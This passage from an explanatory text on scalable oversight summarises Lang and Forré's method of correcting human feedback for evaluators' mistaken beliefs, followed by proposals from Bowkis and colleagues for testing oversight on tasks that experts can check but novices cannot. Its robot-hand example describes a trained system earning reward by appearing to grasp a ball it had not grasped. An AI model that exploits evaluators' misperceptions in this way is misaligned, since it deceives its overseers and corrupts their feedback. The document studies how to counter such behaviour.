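Learning the prior relies on people to judge the hard cases sensibly once they have the right background. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead consider people who misunderstand what they are judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching on video gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. Ordinary training treats that feedback as a reward for holding the hand in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can treat it as a reward for grasping.

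In the general version, each case has features with strengths λₖ, and people assign a value rₖ to each feature. The true value of a case and the feedback it receives are

value = Σ λₖrₖ and feedback = Σ bₖrₖ,

where bₖ is the strength that the evaluator believes feature k to have. With enough feedback and known beliefs, a developer can solve for the rₖ and then calculate the value of cases that the evaluator would misjudge.

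Sometimes the feedback doesn't determine how other answers should be valued. Suppose an evaluator believes that every medical answer citing a guideline is also correct. Feedback of 1 on such an answer shows only that r₁ + r₂ = 1, where r₁ is the value of being correct and r₂ the value of citing a guideline. An incorrect answer with a citation could then have any value. Feedback on one cited answer that the evaluator recognizes as wrong would determine r₂, and therefore r₁. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observed cases linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

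Under these assumptions, feedback on easy cases gives exact values for hard ones. But the formula is itself a linear trend, with features in place of difficulty, and it requires each feature to be worth the same in hard cases as in easy ones. It also requires someone to know the true strengths λₖ. If one feature is whether a proof or a safety argument is correct, knowing its strength requires solving the original problem. Lang and Forré suggest taking a large set of features from an AI model's internal representations, as long as a linear map can translate them into the features people use. They haven't tested this in practice.

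### Tests that someone else can score

To study uncheckable tasks experimentally, researchers need substitutes with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can check but novices can't. For the medical answers, students could supervise the model using the method being tested, while specialists withhold their verdicts until the end. The comparison would show how much the method improves on the students' unaided judgment, and whether it corrects mistakes that most of the students share.

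They also propose using research finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give the model the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project, ask it to continue, and compare its conclusions with what the project eventually found. They could also train models on different proxies and see which proxy best prepares them for this task. Older models would have more finished projects to work on because their training data ends earlier. To test how well a model combines related evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking it to predict sets of correlated events.

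These tests are closer to the real problem than school arithmetic is, because they involve the kind of judgment that a safety assessment needs. But they have a selection problem, because finished projects are mostly ones whose questions turned out to have answers, and experts can score a task only if somebody has learned to do it well. Researchers could vary the gap between novices and experts and plot how quickly supervision gets worse as it widens, but they would still have to extrapolate from that plot to tasks that no expert can check.
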